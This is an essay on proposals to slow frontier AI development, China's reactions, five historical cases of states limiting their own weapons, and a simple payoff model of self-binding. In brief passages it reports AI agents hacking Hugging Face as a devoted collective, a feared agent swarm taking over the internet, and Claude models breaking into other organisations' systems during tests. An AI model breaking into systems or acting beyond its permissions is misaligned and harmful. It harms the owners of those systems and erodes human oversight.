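In *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its next generation. The second was that the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that a more capable swarm of that kind could take over the internet within six to twelve months.

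He proposed three steps. In the first, each leading developer would give outside evaluators such as METR employee-level access to check whether the company was keeping its promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately and unconditionally. In the second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult. In the third, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones, to the extent they could verify it. Training would continue throughout, but more slowly.

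Under Amodei's proposal, American firms would accept limits before China did, which is close to the opposite of a threshold aimed at a rival. He wanted governments to require the other leading companies to match Anthropic's first step.

Amodei argued, however, that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, as Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?*. If they slowed by more, he wrote, "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead", a sentence Shultz (2026) quotes with disapproval in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. Amodei thought such projects would take risks with AI that American companies were taking care to avoid. Even if nothing went wrong, he argued, a Chinese lead would let Beijing dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

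Anthropic's CEO asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, stop smuggling, close off remote access to datacentres abroad and crack down on unauthorised distillation. If governments and companies carried out these measures well, he expected them to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", according to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

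The chip restrictions are supposed to help make the slowdown possible. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger, but public estimates put the American lead at seven or eight months. If American labs can slow only by as much as they lead, most of that year or two has to come from a longer lead. If tighter controls stretched an eight-month lead to eighteen months, American labs could spend the extra ten months on safety and still finish first, because Chinese labs would have fallen further behind.

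In their advisory, the agencies had just called distillation the core of how these Chinese companies develop AI. If that is right, Chinese labs would have less to copy whenever American labs slowed, and would not pull ahead as quickly as Amodei feared. American labs might then be able to slow by more than their current lead, which was supposed to be the ceiling.

Amodei told CBS News the following day that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China did not slow down. According to Shultz, Amodei would grant only that the United States and China could probably sign a treaty against using AI to make weapons for bioterrorism.

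### Containment and chips

The harshest replies appeared within a day and were mostly about motive. The state-run tabloid Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions for containing China. Its editorial, quoted at length in The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026), said Amodei's real aims were to curb Chinese AI, preserve American hegemony in advanced technology and shut China out of global AI governance. A Beijing Daily commentary, *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026) (roughly, "Taking aim at China's AI! America's 'tech right' serves up a Cold War script"), took the same line.

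The Global Times editors also used the word "hypocritical", by which they meant that Amodei was presenting containment as safety. This differs from the charge that he would forbid China something American labs do themselves, and an American lab stopping at the threshold would not answer it.

China's diplomats were more restrained. On 14 September, when asked about the essay, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said all parties should work together, and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. His reported answer did not address pacing. Trump and Xi were due to meet ten days later, which may explain the tone. They went on to set up their AI dialogue despite the quarrel.

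*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry took the essay as "further proof" that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony. The ministry was treating a chief executive's blog post as American policy, although President Trump had just rejected its main proposal. Trump said that weekend that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI wins". In Global Times, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) cited experts who thought that slowing down and refusing to slow down both served to contain China. On that view, no American policy on the speed of AI could count as evidence of good faith. A presidential threshold would meet the same suspicion, with better grounds, since a president has the means to act on it.

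Some of the complaints concerned money. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Li Yong, a trade researcher in Beijing, thought talk of runaway AI gave companies a face-saving excuse for huge investments that had not produced an overwhelming advantage. Such suspicions also exist outside China. Karpf (2026), an American critic who has long dissected technology executives' manifestos, agreed with Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but noted that Amodei's company was winning it.

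The objection to chip controls is more concrete, because Washington could act on it. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms commentator, said Amodei accepted that pacing would eventually need China's cooperation while demanding restrictions to hold China back. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, asked in an Associated Press report carried by ABC News: if the United States wants China's cooperation on safety while restricting its access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

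The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) reports that some analysts already regard export controls as a form of pacing that Washington imposes on China alone. Chinese labs did not agree to the controls and cannot end them, while American labs would slow down by choice and could speed up again. A threshold that applied equally to both countries would not remove this difference, so Beijing could call it unequal even if Washington fully complied.

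Amodei reasonably answers that if Washington gave up the controls, the lead that allows American labs to slow down safely would shrink, and that neither government can yet verify what the other's labs are doing. But this argument gives China no reason to join. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, a legal analysis for Lawfare, Salib (2026) predicts that Beijing will reject any pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He thinks Washington must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal.

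### Did anyone point at the American labs?

In 2026 Chinese critics seldom argued that American labs were closer to an intelligence recursion, though that would be the obvious reply if Washington threatened China over one. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, came nearest in Global Times on 16 September. He said that a country whose lead is getting harder to keep wants everyone else to slow down, and he predicted that no company would do so itself: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

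Two days earlier, in the same newspaper, Chen's (2026) *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* presented the evidence for such an argument but did not quite make it. The article recounts four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. It also reports OpenAI's 1 September announcement that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached the "critical" level for cyber capability, the highest in the company's own framework. An American lab had therefore crossed one of its own written thresholds less than two weeks before Amodei's essay. But Xin Qiang of Fudan University, the expert Chen quotes most, argued only that governance should not become a way to lock in an existing lead, and did not ask American labs to stop.

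Between August and December, the press carried comments on these disputes from seventeen Chinese officials, newspapers and researchers, and ten of them questioned American motives. Only Ma said outright that the leading countries and firms were asking for restraint they would not practise. The count is rough, and because Global Times chose most of the experts, it is better evidence of which arguments state media wanted to print than of what Chinese specialists think.

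The argument was rare for good reasons. Amodei had already asked American firms to slow first, which made it much weaker. It would also have fit poorly with the newspapers' message that China has nearly caught up, because it would have drawn attention to the American lead. Qi's article, for example, cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. Finally, demanding that the leader stop at some point would imply that China should also stop at some point.

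American critics were more willing to apply the argument to their own country. Shultz answered Amodei's warning about Chinese military domination by saying that the United States is the only country that currently relies on AI for military dominance. Bauschard accepted that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but he thought an overwhelming American lead could convince Chinese leaders that their time to act was running out, and so provoke the conflict it was meant to prevent.

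The absence of this argument in September is therefore weak evidence about how Beijing would treat a real threshold. A presidential threat to sabotage a Chinese recursion would not by itself offer any American restraint. China's diplomats could then compare the wording of the threat with what American labs were publishing about themselves, and Ma's complaint would be much easier to make.

Distrust of the leading American companies also exists outside the official press. On 13 September Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, published a blog post that spread widely. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026) translates parts of it. Liu expected AI to match his own specialist programming within a year, and felt he had no choice but to keep working on it, because other companies' models would end his career anyway if he held back. He did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make the most advanced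 AI available to everyone cheaply, and especially did not want Anthropic to control it. He would presumably give little weight to a promise of restraint from either company.

### Shared fears and different remedies

Chinese authorities voiced some of Amodei's fears but rejected his plan. On the same weekend that his essay appeared, China's minister of state security published one setting out six principal risks from AI (Rao 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). He called for China to move faster in building a system to prevent and manage these risks. That week Beijing also issued the third edition of its AI safety governance framework, which covers autonomous agents, cyber threats from advanced models and recursive self-improvement. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher who follows Chinese AI policy, saw "more common ground than people might assume" between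 Amodei and the Chinese government.

Beijing and Washington share only some fears about AI. One of the minister's six risks is a threat to the security of China's political regime, and Washington is unlikely to help protect the Party from that. Even where the two sides fear the same thing, they draw opposite conclusions. The Global Times editors warned that shutting China out of AI innovation would raise the risk that somebody loses control of the technology. Xi repeatedly insisted at the summits that AI stay under human control, but that demand sets no limit on how fast anyone should build it.

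Beijing also has strong domestic reasons not to slow down. The current Five-Year Plan treats spreading AI through the economy as a main strategy for growth, and local governments offer AI companies funding and cheaper rent. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia described AI as a "core sovereignty capability" for Beijing, which has spent years narrowing the gap and would not risk that progress for a pause American firms designed.

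These reasons would remain even if Washington dropped the chip controls and stopped its own labs. They limit how much consistency could achieve, because a government can consider a rule fair and still refuse it.

### The Hong Kong forum

By the end of November, Ma's prediction that no company would slow down looked too strong. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which mainly proposed legislation, and disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next leading model by at least six weeks, until January. Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had slowed its internal work "at a real competitive cost". Six weeks is a small part of a lead of seven or eight months, so Anthropic had given up some time without much risk to its position.

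Two days later, on 2 December, senior Chinese AI advisers discussed the slowdown at a forum in Hong Kong. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) relays the South China Morning Post's account. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" and opposed restrictions that would hold it back because of "one concern or another". None of the three advisers in the account offered a Chinese pause in return. However, none was speaking for the government, and two days is little time for a policy to change.

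Gao accepted limits on systems that could exceed their original design or change their own objectives. This category is narrower than an intelligence recursion. AI systems that designed their own successors exactly as their owners had instructed would be a recursion, but they might never change their objectives. Gao could therefore treat as development a project that Washington called intolerable. His category has an advantage over most American proposals because it depends on how a system behaves and applies equally whichever country built it.

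Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, objected to a few company leaders deciding how fast the field should move. He would let evidence and the market determine the pace and regulate AI like civil aviation, with strict safety requirements that leave companies free to innovate within them. A government could meet part of his objection by setting the rules itself, provided it did not set them for other countries.

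The moderator, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, was more cautious than either. He warned that the companies behind the leading models might not know in advance when a model would exceed the boundaries they had set for it. If he is right, a government that declared a threshold could learn only afterward that its own labs had crossed it.

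## What happened when leading states set limits on earlier technologies?

Leading states have set limits on earlier technologies, including nuclear weapons, atmospheric nuclear tests, biological weapons, commercial hacking and anti-satellite missiles, and most of these limits are old enough to judge. For each of the five, it matters what position the declaring state was in when it set the limit, whether anyone held it to that limit, how its rivals responded, and whether outsiders could check who was complying. None of the five began as a threat of force, and only the hacking agreement followed a public threat of any kind, so they are better evidence about self-binding than about deterrence.

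### The nuclear cut-off date

The United States and the Soviet Union drafted most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature on 1 July 1968. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries had done so: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and, most recently, China, in October 1964. Article I forbids these five to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them, but they can keep their own weapons and build more (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*). Every other member promises never to acquire any.

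The cut-off came after all five had tested and 18 months before the treaty opened for signature, so no other country could qualify by rushing to test a device. Governments without nuclear weapons had wanted a more even treaty. In November 1965 the UN General Assembly had called for "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between countries with nuclear weapons and those without. They got Article VI, in which every member promises to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, with no deadline. The General Assembly endorsed the treaty on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. India abstained and has never joined.

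India exploded a device in May 1974, calling it peaceful, and openly tested weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998. A few months later Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, defended the 1998 tests in a *Foreign Affairs* essay, "Against Nuclear Apartheid". He argued that nuclear weapons could not be legitimate for a few countries and illegitimate for all the others, and that the 1995 decision to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely had made the division permanent. Singh was accusing the five recognized nuclear powers of running an unequal system, not of breaking their own rule, since the ban had never covered them. India also had a security motive. China had beaten it in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb two years later, before the treaty's cut-off date, so the treaty recognized China as a nuclear-weapon state but not India. Nobody can say whether a more equal treaty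 would have kept India from testing.

In the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five recognized nuclear-weapon states accepted only one limit on their own arsenals, Article VI, and it has been a weak one. In 1996 the International Court of Justice unanimously found that Article VI requires states to conclude disarmament negotiations as well as hold them. The American stockpile fell from about 31,000 warheads in 1967 to about 3,700 in 2023, but most of the cuts came with the end of the Cold War, and it is hard to credit the treaty with them.

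Nearly every country still accepted the unequal bargain. About 190 have joined the treaty. Only India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. In March 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Many members had allies to protect them, and all had reason to want their neighbours bound. They could also check on those neighbours to some extent, because the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites in the non-nuclear states, though Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until after the 1991 Gulf War. The five nuclear states that the treaty recognises have no duty to accept inspections.

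A lopsided rule can therefore last for decades. But an American AI threshold that exempted American labs would put China roughly where India was in 1968, able to cross the line and facing a rival that was already allowed to cross it. China would also be offered less than India was, because a bare threat would include neither inspections nor even a vague promise to end the exemption.

### Kennedy's pledge on atmospheric tests

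Kennedy limited his own country first. In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, he announced that the United States would hold no nuclear tests in the atmosphere as long as other states held none. "We will not be the first to resume," he added, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech. In *American University Commencement*, Kennedy (1963) called the declaration "no substitute for a formal binding treaty" but hoped it would help produce one.

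Kennedy spoke of resuming tests because an earlier pause had failed. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty. In September 1961 the Soviet Union began a long series of tests that included the largest explosion ever set off. The United States resumed atmospheric testing the following April, and by the end of 1962 both countries had finished major test series. Kennedy was therefore promising to continue a recent halt, and he kept the right to test underground.

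On 25 July, 45 days after the speech, negotiators in Moscow initialled a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Ministers signed it on 5 August, the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, and it took effect on 10 October. The State Department records that on 26 July the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, that the speech was the best by any president since Roosevelt.

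Khrushchev's praise does not prove that the pledge produced the treaty. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, he had written to Kennedy that the time had come "to put an end once and for all to nuclear tests", according to American University's *JFK's AU Speech* (2013). Kennedy's speech also announced talks that the two governments had already arranged. The pledge probably helped by showing that Kennedy meant what he said, but the Soviet Union had its own reasons to agree.

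Verification largely determined which nuclear tests the 1963 treaty banned. Tests in the atmosphere scatter radioactive debris, which other countries can collect with aircraft far from the site. Underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes, and a ban on them would have required inspections on Soviet soil. Kennedy wanted seven inspections a year and Khrushchev would accept no more than three, so they settled for banning the tests each could detect from outside the other's territory. The United States kept the treaty and then conducted more than 700 underground tests, far more than all the tests it had conducted before 1963.

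France and China refused to sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. Beijing called it a fraud, which was understandable from its position, because three countries that had learned a great deal from atmospheric tests were trying to bar them before China had tested anything. China tested in the atmosphere from 1964 to 1980. France did so until 1974, when its public statements led to the World Court ruling on unilateral declarations. The treaty restrained the two superpowers, which were at a similar stage, but not the states behind them. China accepted a wider ban only when it had caught up, signing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, two months after its last test.

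### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

President Nixon gave up more than Kennedy had and asked for nothing in return. In his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* of 25 November 1969 (Public Papers of the Presidents), he renounced all methods of biological warfare, confined research to defence and asked the Pentagon to arrange disposal of its stocks. The United States had run an offensive programme since the Second World War and held weapons ready for use. The Army finished destroying them by 1973.

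The United States gave up something, but not much, when Nixon renounced biological weapons. He thought their effects were unpredictable and perhaps uncontrollable, and his advisers doubted that they were of much military use to a country with nuclear weapons. They were also cheap, so accepting them would mostly have helped weaker states. Nixon kept the weapons that the armed forces valued more. He retained chemical weapons for retaliation, and his government excluded from these limits the tear gas and herbicides that American troops were using in Vietnam. That exclusion helped to delay Senate approval of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. According to the U.S. State Department, the Senate approved neither the Protocol nor the new biological weapons treaty during Nixon's first term. It approved both in the mid-1970s.

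Nixon's officials also had to decide what the limit covered. The Army had developed two toxins as weapons, but the announcement left the status of toxins unclear because they are poisonous chemicals produced by living things. Nixon renounced them too in February 1970. The secret order behind the announcement, the White House's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), still allowed research into offensive uses of biological agents where defence required it. Making a dangerous germ to test a vaccine involves much the same work as making one for a weapon, so a foreign observer would struggle to tell the two apart.

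At first the Soviet Union seemed to follow. In March 1971 it dropped its insistence on negotiating chemical and biological weapons together, and the Biological Weapons Convention was ready within months. The convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, was signed on 10 April 1972 (Nixon Library, 2023) and took effect in March 1975.

By then Moscow was already breaking it in secret. In 1973 and 1974 the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian drug and vaccine business. Together with military laboratories, it came to employ tens of thousands of people and worked on weapons using anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the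 truth in 1992.

Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head before moving to the United States, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and assumed the Americans had only hidden their programme better. American officials had closed laboratories and destroyed stocks, but this made little difference to people who expected a trick and could not check. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects a breach can consult the other members or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

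Nobody outside held Washington to its renunciation either, because neither side could verify the other's compliance. The armed forces complied because the president commanded them and few officers wanted the weapons back. An AI project is more like a germ laboratory than an atmospheric nuclear test, because it takes place indoors and produces nothing a foreign aircraft could sample. If Beijing doubted an American promise to stay short of an intelligence recursion, honest compliance alone would do little to persuade it.

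### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

In the cyber case, the United States set a limit that allowed its own spying. Two years after Edward Snowden's disclosures, President Obama got China to accept the American distinction between stealing business secrets for companies and spying for national security.

In April 2015 Obama signed an order allowing sanctions on foreign hackers, and by late summer officials were preparing to use it against Chinese companies. On 16 September, days before Xi Jinping's state visit, he called the theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. Of the five cases, this is the closest to a declared AI threshold, because one government named a rival's conduct and warned of consequences, though it threatened sanctions rather than force.

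On 25 September, Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking in order to give companies a competitive advantage. The White House published the commitment the same day in *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015). Appearing with Xi, Obama said that the United States did not engage in economic espionage for commercial gain, so by his account the promise did not require his country to change its behavior.

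Much spying remained outside the agreement. That summer the US government had disclosed that hackers, whom officials believed to be Chinese, had taken the personnel records of more than 21 million people. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, expressed some admiration for the operation and said that American agencies would have done the same given the chance. The 2015 wording does not forbid such an operation, or an American agency breaking into a Chinese company for purposes other than helping a competitor. In March 2020 the Chinese security firm Qihoo 360 accused the CIA of hacking Chinese airlines, oil companies and research institutes for 11 years. Even if that was true, China could not have shown that Washington broke the agreement without proving that the CIA meant the information for American businesses.

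Both governments could sign because each kept the kind of spying it valued most. Washington could call the rule equal because the same words applied to both. Chinese officials gave up something they had never publicly admitted doing, in exchange for avoiding sanctions during a state visit.

China's compliance is hard to judge. In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported that intrusions by Chinese groups had fallen sharply, but it dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. President Xi was reorganising the army and its hacking units during the same period. In November 2018 a senior official at the National Security Agency said that China was well outside the agreement's terms. The following month the Justice Department charged two men it linked to China's Ministry of State Security with a long hacking campaign against technology companies.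 China denied the charges.

Nobody could settle the argument, because whether a theft broke the agreement depended on its intent. A company can sometimes detect that a hacker has copied its files, and investigators can sometimes trace the hacker to a government, but finding out who later used the files is much harder. As a check, the two governments created a high-level dialogue that would meet twice a year to review how well each side answered requests for help. *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*, by Rennack and Theohary, lists the dialogue among commitments that the two countries accepted "in principle". It gave neither side access to the other's hackers. Within two years the Trump administration had merged it into a different dialogue.

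A government that promises not to "knowingly" support private hackers can claim ignorance when they are caught. An American president could also claim ignorance of a recursion at a private lab, and the claim might be true, because federal law requires labs to tell him little.

### Anti-satellite missile tests

On 18 April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer test missiles by destroying satellites. The pledge covers "direct-ascent" weapons, which rise from the Earth and hit a satellite as it passes. The wreckage can circle the planet for decades. "These tests are dangerous, and we will not conduct them," Harris said, and she called on every other country to make the same promise.

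In 2022 the United States pledged not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles. It had destroyed satellites itself, with a missile launched from a fighter aircraft in 1985 and with a Navy missile fired at a failing spy satellite in February 2008. The White House's *New U.S. Commitment on Destructive Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Testing* (2022) called such tests "reckless and irresponsible" and cited China's in 2007 and Russia's in 2021, but not the American ones. Panda and Silverstein (2022), in *The U.S. Moratorium on Anti-Satellite Missile Tests Is a Welcome Shift*, point out that the pledge largely formalized US practice since 2008. They add that it still allows tests against imaginary targets in orbit, which create no debris and teach engineers much of what they need to know. Russia had run such tests before 2021.

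Some lawyers think the pledge binds the United States. The Outer Space Institute's *Statement on the US Destructive ASAT Missile Test Ban* (2022) and McGill University's *Commentary on the US commitment not to conduct direct-ascent anti-satellite testing* both treat it as a unilateral declaration with legal force, like France's statements in 1974. The case for this is good because Harris spoke publicly, named specific conduct and said "we will not". A vice president's office does not automatically carry the power to bind a state, but the White House issued the commitment as national policy. The pledge may therefore be the clearest recent example of a leading state binding itself in law, though the duty covers very little.

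China answered the next day. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on April 19, 2022* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2022), Wang said that the United States had been the first country to test such missiles and had tested them most. He asked why Washington did not also promise never to use them, or to stop testing weapons launched from aircraft or stationed in orbit. He called the pledge part of a "hypocritical practice" of seeking military superiority in the name of arms control. His main complaint was that Washington had drawn the rule around weapons it no longer needed, not that it had broken the rule.

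Russia, China and five other states made the argument at greater length on 26 October 2022 in the *Joint statement on the initiative on undertaking political commitment* (2022), published by Russia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. They called the pledge "a step in the right direction, although insufficient", objecting that it did not stop anyone from building or using the missiles, provided no verification, and would favour states that already had them over developing countries that did not. The last objection resembles India's complaint about the 1967 date, but it was an odd one for Russia and China to make, since both had tested the missiles and would have been among the favoured states.

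The United States then took the pledge to the United Nations. The UN General Assembly's *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing* (2022) calls on all states to make the same commitment. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved the draft on 1 November by 154 votes to 8, with 10 abstentions. Belarus, Bolivia, China, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua, Russia and Syria voted against it. The full Assembly adopted it on 7 December by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions.

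Some governments outside the Russian and Chinese camp shared part of the objection. In the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2022), Sri Lanka said it had abstained because the text did not address research, production and use. India, which had destroyed one of its own satellites in 2019, abstained because it wanted a binding treaty that states could verify. A cut-off, or even the expectation of one, can also lead states to act sooner. Before India's test, some Indian strategists had argued that the country should destroy a satellite before a ban could shut it out, as the 1967 cut-off had done with nuclear weapons.

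The United States has also accused its rivals of hypocrisy. In 2018, American diplomats dismissed Russian and Chinese proposals for a treaty on space weapons as "hollow and hypocritical" because both countries were deploying weapons that threatened satellites (Raju 2026, *Space security governance*). On the day of the committee vote in 2022, Russia's own resolution against being the first to put weapons in space passed by 123 votes to 50, with 4 abstentions. Switzerland said that recent Russian weapons tests had strengthened its doubts about the resolution, but it did not change its vote, abstaining as it had in earlier years.

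By January 2025, 37 countries had followed the American pledge not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*. Russia, China and India had not. Outsiders can check compliance easily, because tracking stations in several countries would detect the debris. The Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* noted in October 2026 that no American missile had destroyed a satellite since 2008, though Congress had never written that restraint into law.

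A month earlier the United States had acknowledged that it operates weapons in orbit, as CNA's *Russia says there is still time to stop an arms race* (2026) reports. The pledge does not cover them, so Washington broke no promise. But Wang had asked about this kind of weapon in 2022, and his complaint now looks stronger. The rivalry has moved to orbital weapons, and *China's recent space test adds to orbital weapon drumbeat* (Lawrence, 2026) reported a new Chinese test in early December.

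### Comparing the five

In four of the cases, the leading state gave up little or nothing that it still wanted. The nuclear powers exempted themselves, Kennedy stopped a kind of test he could replace, Obama banned a practice that he said his government did not follow, and the Biden administration gave up tests that the United States had not run for 14 years. Nixon closed a working programme, but his generals would hardly miss it. None of these leaders renounced something that their own scientists were racing to achieve. An American promise to stay short of an intelligence recursion would require that, since OpenAI is aiming for an automated researcher by 2028.

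Rivals' behaviour depended more on their own interests and on what others could see than on the leader's sincerity. Khrushchev and Kennedy could detect each other's atmospheric tests, and both kept the ban. Nixon made a more generous offer on biological weapons, but the Soviet government cheated where others could not inspect. Visibility alone was not enough, though. Russia and China refused the pledge against destructive anti-satellite tests, even though anyone can see the debris.

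| Limit | Where the declarer stood | Was it held to the line? | What rivals did | Could others check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, cut-off of 1 January 1967 | Already across, with four others | Exempt, apart from a vague duty to negotiate disarmament | Nearly all states joined. India stayed out and tested in 1974 and 1998 | Yes for non-nuclear members, imperfectly. No duty on the five |
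| Kennedy's pledge on atmospheric tests, June 1963 | Had just finished a major series and could test underground | Yes, by treaty from October 1963 | The Soviet Union signed within two months. China and France refused | Yes, from fallout |
| Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons, November 1969 | Had weapons and an active programme | Complied, with no outside check | The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and secretly expanded its programme | No |
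| US–China agreement on commercial hacking, September 2015 | Said it did not do what the agreement banned | Its other spying was outside the terms | Chinese intrusions fell for a time. Washington alleged breaches by 2018 | Barely, because the test was intent |
| US pledge on anti-satellite missile tests, April 2022 | Had destroyed satellites in 1985 and 2008 and then stopped | Yes, though the pledge left other space weapons free | 37 other countries joined by January 2025. Russia and China refused | Yes, from debris |

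These five cases can suggest patterns but cannot prove them. They are well known partly because a government declared a limit. Cases in which a leading state considered a limit and decided against it leave much less of a record. A different selection might have made leaders look more generous or rivals more honest.

These cases also differ from AI in who does the work. All but the cyber agreement concern weapons that governments built, owned and tested, and even the cyber agreement covered what governments did or knowingly supported. For example, the people who ran the US atmospheric nuclear tests worked for Kennedy when he decided to stop them.

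## Does expecting reciprocity make a leading state more or less willing to declare?

An AI threshold that bound American labs would require Washington to give up something it still wants. Most earlier limits did not require this of the states that set them. A president might accept the loss if he expected Beijing to copy his restraint. How confident he would need to be depends on how much he would lose by stopping, and a small model can illustrate this trade-off.

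### A model of the choice

Suppose a government is deciding whether to announce that no state may begin an intelligence recursion. Let b, a number from 0 to 1, measure how firmly the announcement holds the government's own labs to the same limit. At 0, the announcement is only a threat to rivals and the labs carry on as before, while at 1 the labs stop too.

The announcement may persuade the rival to hold back. The threat alone raises the chance of that by a, and the declarer's own restraint raises it by a further s times b. So s measures reciprocity, and if it is zero, the rival ignores what the declarer's labs do. Since a chance cannot exceed 1, a + s can be at most 1.

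B is what the rival's restraint is worth to the declarer, K is the cost of stopping its own labs, and H is the hypocrisy cost it pays if they cross the line. Compared with saying nothing, the net gain from declaring is:

(a + s·b)B − bK − (1 − b)H

For a leading state with a = 0.1, B = 100, K = 60 and H = 10, the expression reduces to b(100s − 50). A bare threat has a net payoff of zero, because the 10 points the state gains by frightening the rival equal the 10 it loses through hypocrisy. Self-binding is worthwhile only if s exceeds 0.5, meaning that stopping the state's own labs raises the probability of the rival's restraint by more than 50 percentage points.

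A trailing state has less to give up, because its labs could not reach the threshold soon anyway. If its K is 10 and nothing else changes, the net gain is 100sb, which is positive for any s above zero.

| Rival's response to example (s) | Leading state, half bound | Leading state, fully bound | Trailing state, fully bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −15 | −30 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 15 | 30 | 80 |

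These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of the quantities for AI. The comparison between the two states is more reliable than the figures, because it assumes only that the leader loses more by stopping than the other state does.

A higher hypocrisy cost gives a leading state a reason to avoid hypocrisy, but it can do so by staying silent as well as by stopping its own labs. Suppose H rises from 10 to 30 and s is 0.4. A bare threat now loses 20 points, while a fully bound leader still loses 10 because it never incurs H. Silence loses nothing, so the leader does best by staying silent. The licence effect works in the same way, since it adds to the loss from a threat that the leader's own labs ignore.

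### What the model leaves out

Secrecy matters most, because a rival can respond only to restraint that it believes in. If Chinese officials believed in only half of Washington's restraint, the leader's gain would fall to b(50s − 50), which is positive only if s exceeds 1, and that is impossible. The trailing state would still gain. A leading state therefore needs verification more than a trailing one does, although inspectors would also see more of its secrets.

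More rivals make the leader's position worse. Suppose s is 0.6 and the leader stops completely. A single rival then holds back with probability 0.7, and the leader gains 10 points. Now suppose there are two such rivals, acting independently, and their restraint helps the leader only if both hold back. The probability that both do is 0.49, and the leader loses 11 points.

A rival might wrongly conclude that an American lab had crossed the line and resume its own work, or attack. The model omits this risk and the harm from carrying out the threat, which could mean war. It also assumes the government can choose b freely, though Washington has no quick legal way to stop a private lab.

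Another omission makes the model too pessimistic about self-binding. It subtracts 60 points from the leader for stopping whatever the rival does, but a leader that stops alongside its rival keeps its lead. If the leader lost 60 points by stopping alone and only 30 when both stopped, full self-binding would benefit it once s passed about 0.36.

### When would each side want a line?

The trailing state should want a limit early, while its labs are far from reaching it, because its K rises as it catches up. The leading state would rather wait until it has what it wanted from the work and would lose little by giving up the rest, as with the 1967 nuclear cut-off and Kennedy's 1963 pledge. The two states therefore seldom want the same limit at the same time.

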